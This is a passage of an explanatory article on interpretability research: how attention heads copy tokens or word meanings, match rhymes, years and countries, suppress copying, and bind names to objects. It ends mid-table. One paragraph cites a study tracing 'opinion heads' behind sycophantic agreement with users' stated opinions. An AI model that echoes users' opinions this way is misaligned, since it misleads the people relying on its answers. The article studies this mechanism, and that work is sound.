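3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but at the last random token before the final "w", give one head the output it had on the clean prompt.
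4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

The second token of the word is a useful test because it lies two tokens ahead of the patched position. A head that copied only the next token would raise the probability of "w" but carry no information about "ax".

The token-copying test puts random tokens where "waxwing" was and measures the probability of the very next token.

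```
concept-copying score = average over words of
    P(second token of the word, with the head's clean output)
  − P(second token of the word, without it)

token-copying score = average over random sequences of
    P(next random token, with the head's clean output)
  − P(next random token, without it)
```

For the concept-copying score, Feucht and colleagues used 1,024 names and other subjects from a dataset of factual statements. They tested four open models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

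Each head had only a small effect on its own. The highest concept-copying score in Llama-2-7B was 0.0011, a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point and roughly ten times the second-highest score. The case for concept heads therefore depends on experiments that remove or patch many of them together.

Even so, the scores seem to identify different heads, since they were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B. The highest-scoring concept heads were mostly a little before the middle of the network, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers.

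As a control, the team checked whether any heads raised the probability of the second token in a random sequence. Some did, but the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names. This suggests that concept heads do more than copy two arbitrary tokens at once.

### The next token or the end of the next word

A token induction head attends to the token it is about to copy. Feucht and colleagues expected concept heads to attend to the end of a word, because earlier research found that models usually store information about a multi-token word at its last token. In one example, the model was repeating a phrase and had reached the word before "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane". The token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane", which the exact lookup program would never return here.

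To measure this across many words, the team multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector and rescaled the results to sum to one. This reduces the influence of attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, the token-copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept-copying score had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the end of the next word.

Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that a linear relationship explains, about 40 per cent for token heads and 19 per cent for concept heads. Seeing a head attend to the end of a word is therefore only modest evidence that it copies the whole word.

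Some heads copied both tokens and word meanings. Head 2 in layer 11 of Llama-2-7B had the third-highest token-copying score, but it also put considerable attention on the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

### Removing each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues gave the models numbered lists to find out what each kind of head does. A prompt might list ten French words, then the English translations of the first nine, and end with "10." for the model to complete. Other lists used synonyms, antonyms, capital letters, or exact copies of English words or random tokens. The researchers replaced the outputs of more and more of the highest-scoring heads with average values. They ran 1,024 prompts per task and scored only the first token of the answer.

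| Task | Example | Llama-2-7B without token heads | Llama-2-7B without concept heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | froid → cold | Mostly unaffected | Large drop |
| Synonyms | large → big | Mostly unaffected | Large drop |
| Antonyms | messy → neat | Mostly unaffected | Large drop |
| Uppercasing | coin → COIN | Stays high | Stays high |
| Copying nonsense | random tokens | Fails | Mostly unaffected |
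| Copying English | coin → coin | Stays high | Stays high |

The opposite results for translation and nonsense are the best evidence for two kinds of copying. If the ablations had damaged the model in general, removing either kind of head should have hurt both tasks. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by token or by meaning. The result for synonyms is less informative because the intact model was already poor at them.

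These tasks require approximate copying but not approximate matching. The model can find the right French word by matching "10." exactly with the earlier "10.", but it then has to read "froid" and write "cold". Concept heads therefore support the part of Olsson and colleagues' proposal about B*, while the fruit and furniture experiments bear on the part about A*.

The separation was less clean in other models. Llama-3-8B seemed to use both kinds of head for capital letters. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also damaged the copying of nonsense, so more of its heads may do both jobs. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms too. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but they suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused because Pythia trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others.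 The models also differ in other ways.

Removing concept heads from Llama-2-7B damaged translation less when each French word was a single token. Token heads can probably help in that case, since the vector for a whole-word token can also carry the word's meaning.

### Paraphrasing when exact tokens are needed

The team then removed 32 token heads from each model and prompted it to copy whole sentences. They put the sentence in the prompt twice to encourage copying, but Llama-2-7B paraphrased it. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", "in many cases" became "many times", and "not without pleasure" disappeared. The first change replaced an unusual preposition with the usual one, as one might expect if the model retained the phrase's meaning but not its exact wording.

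They also tried a short piece of Python that starts with an empty list, loops over the positions in another list, and adds the items at even-numbered positions. With its token heads removed, Llama-3-8B replaced the loop with a list comprehension, a single line that builds the same list using different tokens.

Only Llama-3-8B managed this. Llama-2-7B also wrote a list comprehension that looked reasonable, but it took items out of nested lists and tested a variable that the line never set, so it did something different from the original code.

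Translation requires copying by meaning, but this kind of copying can fail where the exact tokens matter. Changing one preposition makes a quotation inaccurate, replacing a variable name with a synonym can break a program, and a random password has no meaning to copy. An intact model can usually rely on its token heads for such text, so these examples only show what the word-meaning heads can do alone.

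Feucht and colleagues give only a handful of paraphrases, and they chose the number 32 because it changed the wording without stopping the copying altogether. On a list of English words, the effect of the same ablation varied by model. Llama-3-8B copied the words but left out the numbers, Llama-2-7B wrote new sentences containing some of the words, and OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B copied none of them.

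### Copying a meaning into another language

If concept heads carry the meaning of a word, their output should be usable in any language the model handles. Feucht and colleagues tested this with two translation prompts. In the first, the model had to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and in the second, a Japanese word with a different meaning into Chinese. When they patched the concept heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second, the model often wrote the Chinese word for "child".

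The Italian answer was correct in the original prompt, so heads that carried its tokens should have pushed the model towards Italian. In Llama-2-7B, the effect was strongest with about 80 heads patched, which was also the number at which the ablations most clearly separated translation from nonsense copying. The team found similar effects in Llama-3-8B and for other combinations of languages. Their scoring was lenient, counting an answer as correct if it contained an accepted translation or was part of one.

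Another set of heads seems to control the output language. Researchers call these function-vector heads because their outputs can make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, in a new context. Patching them from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one changed the output to English but kept the word's meaning. The same patch from Spanish-Italian into Japanese-Chinese did not switch the output to Italian, so this control is less reliable.

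The two sets also overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score was also the strongest function-vector head. Feucht and colleagues cite concurrent work by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that function-vector heads matter more than token induction heads for learning a task from examples. This finding complicates the case that induction heads are the main mechanism of such learning.

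Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found a similar division for whole sentences. They gave models example translations and then corrupted them. Putting the translations into various wrong languages revealed the heads that carry the target language. Replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language revealed the heads that carry the correspondence in meaning. The top 5 per cent of heads for each had about 23 per cent of their members in common (a Jaccard index of 0.13), where two random sets would share about 5 per cent. They didn't calculate concept-copying scores, so these may not be the same heads as those that copy tokens and word meanings.

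According to *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), the heads that matter for translation are largely the same across language pairs, though those for Hebrew and Hindi differ more. Removing ten of these translation heads also weakened the models' preference for grammatical sentences in all eight target languages tested, so the heads are not used only for translation.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) gives further evidence that concept heads carry meaning. The researchers added up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B and used the result as a filter on the model's internal vectors. A classic test of such vectors is to subtract "Greece" from "Athens", add "China", and check whether the nearest word is "Beijing". The filter raised accuracy from 47 to 80 per cent. A filter made from token heads worked better for changes of spelling,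 such as "code" to "coding". These results support the distinction with a different method, though the model and some of the researchers are the same as in the earlier work.

### Training with less exact copying

In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, so concept heads might develop from token heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether a model needs strong exact copying first. They trained a one-billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on any token that completed a pair already seen in the text, which applied to 31.7 per cent of the training tokens. This removed much of the reward for induction.

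After 5,000 training steps, the model repeated random sequences with 13.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. A control that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5 per cent, so the loss of training data didn't cause the drop.

Concept heads still formed. On 34 tasks whose answers the model couldn't extract from the question, it averaged 19.5 per cent at the end of training, close to the ordinary model's 20.6. It did better than the ordinary model, with 22.1 per cent against 15.1, when the examples in the prompt never had the same answer as the question. These abilities therefore don't seem to require strong exact copying. The evidence is weaker for translation, where both models scored below 7 per cent, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind.

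The tokens for "National" with and without a leading space have a cosine similarity of 0.84 in the ordinary model's embeddings, so a model can learn to copy from a pair that is nearly the same as an earlier one. Şahin and colleagues trained another model, ignoring errors on these near-identical pairs as well as on exact ones. Its accuracy on random repetition ended 89 per cent below the ordinary model's, compared with 66 per cent below when they excluded only exact pairs.

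This suggests that near matches in ordinary text help teach induction. But the stricter rule left out 52.5 per cent of the training tokens, and the random control covered only the smaller omission, so some of the extra drop may come from having fewer tokens to learn from.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite change, adding a component that copies tokens from the context. Models with 1.7 billion parameters copied random sequences better with this component. The models with the component also had only 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. A dedicated component therefore seems able to replace many of the heads that copy tokens in an ordinary model.

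### When token and meaning point to different answers

Copying the latest pronoun and using the meaning of a word can give different answers. Suppose a text introduces a technician as "they", then mentions a customer as "she", and continues, "The technician said that". The correct pronoun is "they". Copying the most recent pronoun gives "she", and a model that has learned a stereotype about technicians may predict "he".

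Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, found evidence of all three influences inside the models they tested. They located directions in the models' activations that carried each influence, then swapped that information between prompts and checked whether the prediction changed. In their analysis of attention heads, the tendency to repeat the latest pronoun depended on token copying spread over many heads. The correct pairing and the stereotype shared a more localised route that copies the occupation and its pronoun as a unit.

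Copying tokens can produce "she" because it was the last pronoun in the text. Copying word meanings can produce "they", but also "he", which the text never used for the technician.

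## Heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match rhymes, years and countries

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 language model, one attention head matches "gleam" to "dream" and copies the line break that came after "dream". Another attends from the name of a country to a city in a different country. Comparing tokens doesn't explain either pattern, but Anthropic researchers explained much of both by comparing features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to a describable property, such as a vowel sound or a connection with Zambia.

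The standard test for induction heads counts only identical tokens as matches, so it can miss heads that match rhymes, years or countries. A plausible feature label can also suggest the wrong rule. For example, one head seemed to link the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999, but the link stopped at 1986.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes QK attribution, a method for explaining why a head attended to a particular position. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to approximate the residual-stream vector at each position as a sum of features, each with an activation that measures how strongly it is present. Multiplying out the attention score then gives one term for each pair of query feature and key feature.

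```
vector at query position i:  x_i = sum of u_a f_a + bias + error
vector at key position j:    x_j = sum of w_b f_b + bias + error

attention score:  s_ij = sum over all pairs (a, b) of u_a × w_b × M_ab
                         + terms that involve a bias or an error
coefficient:      M_ab = (W_Q f_a) · (W_K f_b) / √d
```

Here f_a and f_b are feature directions, and u_a and w_b are their activations. The coefficient M_ab depends only on the head's weights and the feature directions, so it is the same for every text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes such coefficients as potentials, because a pair adds to the score only when both of its features are active. As few as one or two pairs can be important. In a head that *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examines, one pair interacts much more strongly than any other.

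An exact lookup would need a large coefficient between "the current token is X" and "the token before this was X", and coefficients near zero for all other pairs. The formula equally allows a large coefficient between two different properties.

### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". An exact lookup would do the same, but the heads that carried "Sally" forward matched names in general and, more specifically, the names of aunts and uncles.

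To test this, the team chose the heads that contributed most to the copying, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from those heads' keys at "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The team had to change many heads, probably because later heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.

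The experiment shows that the model needed these features on this prompt, but not how loose the match is. A prompt with both an aunt and an uncle would test this better, because the feature's label covers both.

A second prompt, about Aunt Mary Sue, ends in "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". Two kinds of match contributed independently. Query features for "Mary" interacted with key features for "token after 'Mary'", much as in an exact lookup. Features for the names of aunts and uncles also interacted with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak.

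With invented numbers, the score at "Sue" could add up as follows. The coefficients already include the division by √d.

| Query feature | Key feature | Activations | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Token after "Mary" | 2 × 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | Name of aunt or uncle | 1 × 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Mary" | Name of aunt or uncle | 2 × 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | Token after "Mary" | 1 × 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
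| Bias and error terms | | | | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | | | **6.0** |

Suppose the text also mentions Mary Poppins and Aunt Sally, and the bias and error terms are the same everywhere. "Poppins" follows "Mary" but isn't an aunt's name, so it scores 4.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 4.5. "Sally" is an aunt's name but doesn't follow "Mary", so it scores 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8. If attention is split among only these three positions, "Sue" gets 0.81 of the weight, "Poppins" 0.18 and "Sally" 0.01. Without "Sue", "Poppins" would get 0.94.

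Even the earlier step of the Aunt Sally example, in which other heads carry "Aunt" forward to "Sally", seemed to involve categories. Query features for first names interacted with key features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". In the two-layer models, attending to the previous position almost completely explained this kind of head. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their analysis, so it is unclear how much the categories add beyond position.

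QK attribution also explains attention scores rather than attention weights. A position can get most of the weight because its score is high or because the scores at other positions are low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms at every position but have no automatic way to find which other positions mattered.

### Matching "gleam" with "dream"

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing what a head does across a large collection of text. The tool shows the passages where a head attends most strongly and can run QK attribution on any pair of positions. It can also run attribution on the OV circuit, which splits the head's output into pairs of features, one at the attended position and one that the head writes.

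In a poem, one induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku made some ordinary matches. For example, at the second part of "I'm", it attended to the token that had followed an earlier "I'm". But it attended most strongly from "gleam", which had not appeared before, to the line break after "dream".

| Part of the head | Feature read | Feature it interacts with |
|---|---|---|
| QK circuit | "-ea" sound at the end of a line (query) | Line break after an "ee" sound (key) |
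| OV circuit | Current token is a line break (value) | Predict a line break (output) |

The QK circuit works as it does in literal induction, except that it compares sounds instead of tokens. The OV circuit copies the line break literally. In the terms used for word-meaning heads, which carry a word's sense forward, this head combines approximate matching with exact copying.

The copied line break is a sensible prediction because if "dream" ended a line, a word that rhymes with it probably does too. The exact lookup program would return `None` here. The head's match isn't useful at the first part of "gleam", which the tokenizer splits in two. The head also attends to the line break from there, but the right prediction is the rest of the word. Other parts of the model presumably outweigh the head in that case.

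Luger and colleagues also found induction heads that match antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", the first items of different lists, and words across languages. They mention these only briefly and don't count the heads of each kind. In their survey, early-layer induction heads often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely. This fits Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that heads work more abstractly when they read the output of earlier layers.

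### Why token-based scores miss approximate matches

Researchers still usually find induction heads by their prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens, as *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) does. Random sequences seldom contain rhymes, translations or pairs of antonyms, and the score would not count attention to what followed them anyway. HeadVis computes its induction score on ordinary text, which has plenty of such pairs, but it also averages only over places where the current token has an identical earlier copy. A head that puts 0.8 of its weight on the right position after every rhyme, but only 0.1 after an exact repeat, therefore gets an induction score of 0.1.

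The poetry head is easier to find because it also matches identical tokens. A head that matched only rhymes could be missing from any list of top induction heads, so we can't use such a list to measure how common approximate matching is.

Most large-scale tools have this limitation. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website. They ranked heads by induction score to find their example, a head in the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata". Anthropic's released code, *headvis*, computes every metric for a head from its attention scores or weights. Splitting a score into features also requires a trained sparse dictionary, and the researcher must inspect one pair of positions at a time.

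A low score on the tests for prefix matching and copying also doesn't rule out approximate matching. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies ten "opinion heads" that carry a user's stated opinion into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer. Only seven of the model's 1,024 heads pass both tests, and none of them is an opinion head. Yet the opinion heads can carry an opinion that describes an answer without sharing any tokens with it. Their low scores are good evidence that they don't copy literally, but don't show whether they match descriptions to answers in the way the poetry head matches sounds.

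We can't fix the score just by counting similar tokens as matches. "Gleam" and "dream" match by sound, "aunt" and "uncle" by kinship, and the first items of two lists by position. We would have to specify the relation in advance, and that relation is usually what we're trying to find.

### Years from 1000 to 1986

After finding a relation, researchers still have to check how far it extends. Luger and colleagues examined an early-layer head that previous work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. On a wider range of text, the head attended from one line break to an earlier one, from a later part of a long word to an earlier part ("ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability"), and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them.

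The last behaviour depends on the tokenizer, which splits 1776 into "1" and "776". QK attribution paired a query feature for "776" with a key feature for "1". Although these tokens don't resemble each other, the head links them because they are parts of one number. Since the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 this way, the obvious description is that the head links the parts of all such years.

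Luger and colleagues then tried different years in a fixed prompt. The head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cut-off, and they show it for a single prompt, so it might fall elsewhere in other texts. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed it. An attribution explains the score only for the year being examined, so experimenters have to vary the input to find where the rule stops.

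The head was relatively easy to study because its three behaviours formed separate clusters in its queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated, but they haven't split the head into three simpler heads and checked that these reproduce the original.

### Attending to the city that doesn't belong

A middle-layer head in the same model mostly attended between places, people and team names, but the relation wasn't clear at first. From "Knicks" it attended to "Kidd", though Jason Kidd is better known as a Nets player. In a sentence the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" more than to "Modrić", though only Modrić played for Real Madrid.

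The researchers guessed that the head attends to whatever doesn't belong and tested this on 185 sentences. Each sentence listed five cities and stated that all were in a certain country, although one was foreign. At the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any other in 98 per cent of the sentences. Picking a city at random would select the foreign one 20 per cent of the time.

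Luger and colleagues used the head's weights to explain how it matches countries with cities. They computed a query for each country and a key for each city in short neutral phrases, then subtracted the average country query from each query and the average city key from each key. They compared the resulting queries and keys by cosine similarity.

| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
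| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |

In the residual stream, a country is somewhat similar to its own cities, but the head's query and key matrices reverse this. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. Foreign cities have near-zero similarity to the country, and the head attends to them only because the country's own cities score lower. If four of the country's own cities score −3 and one foreign city scores 0, the foreign city gets 0.83 of the attention across the five.

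If all five cities are local and score −3, they get equal weights and can still receive attention unless it goes to other tokens. This may partly explain why, in some ordinary texts, the head attended between places in the same region with no odd one out. The head also attended strongly in other texts that had nothing to do with places. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does.

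In one puzzling case, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest pair in the QK attribution was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at "a". The later head was responding to these features, which a reader can't infer from the word "a" alone.

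The researchers then replaced "Ivory Coast" in the text. With "Zambia", the attention on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, to 0.10. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. This supports same-set suppression, since Zambia and its capital gave much lower attention than most other countries. But the median is also far below 0.87, so being a different country from Zambia explains only part of the attention from "Ivory".

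Kamath and colleagues found a similar preference for mismatches when they asked the model whether a banana is yellow or red. Some heads, which they call concordance heads, attended to "banana" more when the colour fitted, while discordance heads attended to it more when the colour was wrong. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of both groups flipped the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". This change is direct evidence that the comparisons affect what the model writes, which the 185 sentences about cities don't provide.

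### A similarity that one head learns

Unlike the country head, which makes related things dissimilar, another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku makes nearly unrelated features similar. In multiple-choice questions, this head attends to the answer the model has marked as correct and copies its label. It does something comparable when the model labels the sentiment of a text or continues a dialogue between two speakers.

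These tasks activate different features. Luger and colleagues took the "correct answer" feature and looked for others that gave the head similar keys. They found features that also mark content as relevant in some way. These are almost at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them to similar keys. The similarity behind an approximate match is therefore specific to each head, and how close two words or features are elsewhere in the model may not predict whether the head will match them.

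Luger and colleagues think this head probably has one general function, finding the content the model is about to repeat. But they had checked only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test on the rest. With a description like "marked as relevant", almost any strong attention could count as a success.

Researchers have used other methods to find matches by meaning in open models. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) breaks a head's matrices into their main directions and labels these automatically. It describes a head in Llama 3.2-1B that gives high scores to pairs such as "pumpkin" in the query and "Halloween" in the key. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues split the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, some of which represent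 categories of meaning.

A single head may also be the wrong unit to describe. Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, but they had no confirmed example in a real language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces. The pieces in its attention layers usually spanned several heads, even for attending to the previous token. It isn't yet clear whether the same is true of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

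### A head that matches predicted words

In the examples so far, the query mostly described the current token or its context. A query can also contain the model's current guess about the next token. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found this in head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small.

Suppose the text is "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers tend to repeat words from the context, so they predict "love". The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the probability of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. An experimenter who assumed the query described the current token would record a strange approximate match between "and" and "love".

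To test the explanation, the team built an artificial query for each token from the vector the model uses to predict it, and a key from the token's representation after the first MLP layer. For 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary, the token's query scored highest with its own key.

GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, so the head might just have been matching similar vectors. To check this, the team built the queries from current tokens, in the same way as the keys, and the identical token ranked much lower. The head therefore compares a predicted token with earlier tokens, and testing whether the current token has occurred before would miss its function.

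The OV circuit suppresses attended tokens instead of copying them. For 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. The team then removed everything the head did except copy suppression. This reduced version reproduced 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions when measured by KL divergence, and 45 per cent when measured by the absolute change in loss.

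Earlier researchers had studied the head on narrower tasks, where it seemed to work against the correct answer. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) discusses similar claims that the head helps GPT-2 output facts rather than false statements from the prompt. The paper suggests that the head may suppress copying more generally, including copying of true statements.

McDougall and colleagues thought that such heads might form to correct early, naive copying, and they proposed checking models partway through training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports such checks on models with 160 million parameters. Harmful copying first appeared at step 1,800 and helpful suppression at step 6,000. This order fits the idea but doesn't prove that the copying caused the suppression.

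The head also suppresses related forms of the token it attends to. In 42 per cent of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed, but the head suppressed another token more. In 90 per cent of these cases, that other token was a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

The matching may be approximate too. When the team recalculated the attention using only how strongly the model predicted each exact token, they recovered 25 per cent of the head's effect. When they also included related forms and adjusted the scores separately for each vocabulary token, they recovered 61 per cent. They made both changes together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from related forms. Some of the attention also depended on a part of the query unrelated to the predicted token's vector, and the team couldn't identify what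 that part represents.

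## Retrieving the right item when many names and objects are paired

The heads described so far match tokens by properties such as identity, sound or meaning. A head can also match by order, so a question about the fifth person in a list draws its attention to the fifth object. These matches are inexact because models represent "fifth" much like "fourth" and "sixth". Models seem to compensate by also using the specific words in the question, which usually puts the right item well ahead of the others.

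### What an index would do

Suppose the text "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam, Cara loves tea" is followed by a question about one of the people or foods. A program would build one index from people to foods and another from foods to people.

```python
loves    = {"Ann": "pie", "Bob": "jam", "Cara": "tea"}
loved_by = {food: person for person, food in loves.items()}

loves["Bob"]       # "jam"
loved_by["jam"]    # "Bob"
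loves.get("Dan")   # None
```

The index works equally well for the first pair and the fifth, and adding more pairs doesn't make it less accurate.

A simple induction head can't retrieve the right object. If the prompt ends "What does Bob love? Answer:", the current token is a colon, so the head looks for earlier colons, which doesn't help find what Bob loves. Information about "Bob" first has to reach the last position, where a later head can use it in its query.

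### Tags for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models mark the members of each pair with a shared tag, called a binding ID. They gave models texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lived in. On their account, LLaMA-30B adds one vector to its representation of "Alice" and another to that of "France", and these vectors mark both words as belonging to the first pair.

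To test this, they estimated the difference between first-pair and second-pair tags from 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries. The model now paired Alice with Thailand, and its accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the people's tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

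The tag doesn't depend on a token's exact position in the text. Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information until the two people had traded places, and the answers hardly changed.

The model compares these tags only approximately. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with others at varying distances apart. When two tags were close together, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing between two pairs. They speculated that certain attention heads compare the tags, but they studied the model's representations, not its heads.

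*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that a low-rank subspace of the activations mainly encodes the order of the pairs and determines which items the model binds together. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a head could use such information. The query holds a pointer, the key holds a matching address, and the OV circuit copies the information stored at that address to the query's position.

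### Three ways to find a partner

Most of this early evidence came from texts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 and found that order alone no longer explained the answers. They distinguish three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism uses the pair's place in the list. For a question about Bob, it retrieves the food from the second pair.
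- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. It looks for the pair that contains "Bob".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. For "Who loves jam?", it points directly to "Bob".

A model that reads from left to right needs something like the reflexive mechanism. When the model processes "Bob", it hasn't yet reached "jam", so the key at "Bob" can't contain "jam". Instead, the position of "jam" holds a pointer to "Bob". When "jam" appears again in the question, the model copies this pointer to the last position and uses it there to find "Bob".

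All three mechanisms give the same answer on an ordinary prompt. To tell them apart, the team used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They copied the last token's vector from the model's run on one text into its run on another, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

In one example, the original text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The other text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The model's answer after the transplant shows which information it used.

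| Information from the other text | What it selects in the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Second pair (positional) | Joe's pair | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | Ann's pair | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the choice | Tim's pair | tea |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the vector already contained the answer itself. To check, the team changed the other text so that its answer was "cod", which didn't appear in the original text. The model did not answer "cod". This is the expected result if the vector held a pointer, since the original text had no "cod" to point to. When the team moved the vector one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it was able to name a food that was absent from the original text.

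Nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, ran on two tasks. Two of the smaller models also ran on eight more tasks. Most tasks used groups of three items, such as a musician, a style and an instrument.

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer at either end of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the group that the positional mechanism indicated. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the question asked for the last member of a group, and the reflexive mechanism when it asked for the first.

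The experiment was designed to make the mechanisms conflict, so the 20 per cent doesn't measure the models' accuracy in the middle of a list. When the team made the positional mechanism agree with whichever of the other two mattered more, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the correct answer.

The team also tried transplants in which the queried name or the answer was missing from the original text. The model then relied on order and often chose a nearby item, whereas the index would have returned `None`.

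### Why order blurs in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify, from a model's internal vectors, which group the model was processing or retrieving. The first and last groups were easy to identify, but those in the middle overlapped, and the overlap grew as the list got longer. Padding shorter lists with filler to the length of a 20-group list changed the results only slightly, so the number of groups mattered more here than the number of tokens, although long documents also cause errors of their own.

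Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, proposes that a question moves the vector at the last token towards an "address" for the first, second or third fact, and that different texts share these addresses. In this account, the addresses are closer together in the middle of a list, so a small disturbance can move the vector closer to a neighbouring address than to the correct one.

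For example, suppose random noise shifts the vector along the line between its own address and a neighbouring one. If the addresses are four standard deviations of the noise apart, the vector ends up closer to the neighbour 2.3 per cent of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, this rises to 15.9 per cent.

Zhou tested whether different texts share addresses. He or she is not specified, so the test is described directly: the average change between questions about one fact and another was added to the vector for a new list of four facts. This made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the intended fact in 84.1 per cent of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 53.9 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 36.2 per cent. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. The low figure for Llama suggests that a shared address is only part of what that model uses.

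The addresses follow the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96 per cent of such cases, the vector for a question about the third person was closer to the second address than to the third.

### Ten pairs, with the fifth correct

Suppose a head has to find the fifth of ten pairs. Its positional score is 0 for the fifth pair and falls for the others by their squared distance from the fifth, divided by 4.5. In the last column, the fifth pair also gets a lexical bonus of 3.

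| Distance from the right pair | Pairs at that distance | Positional score | Weight on each pair | Weight with lexical bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
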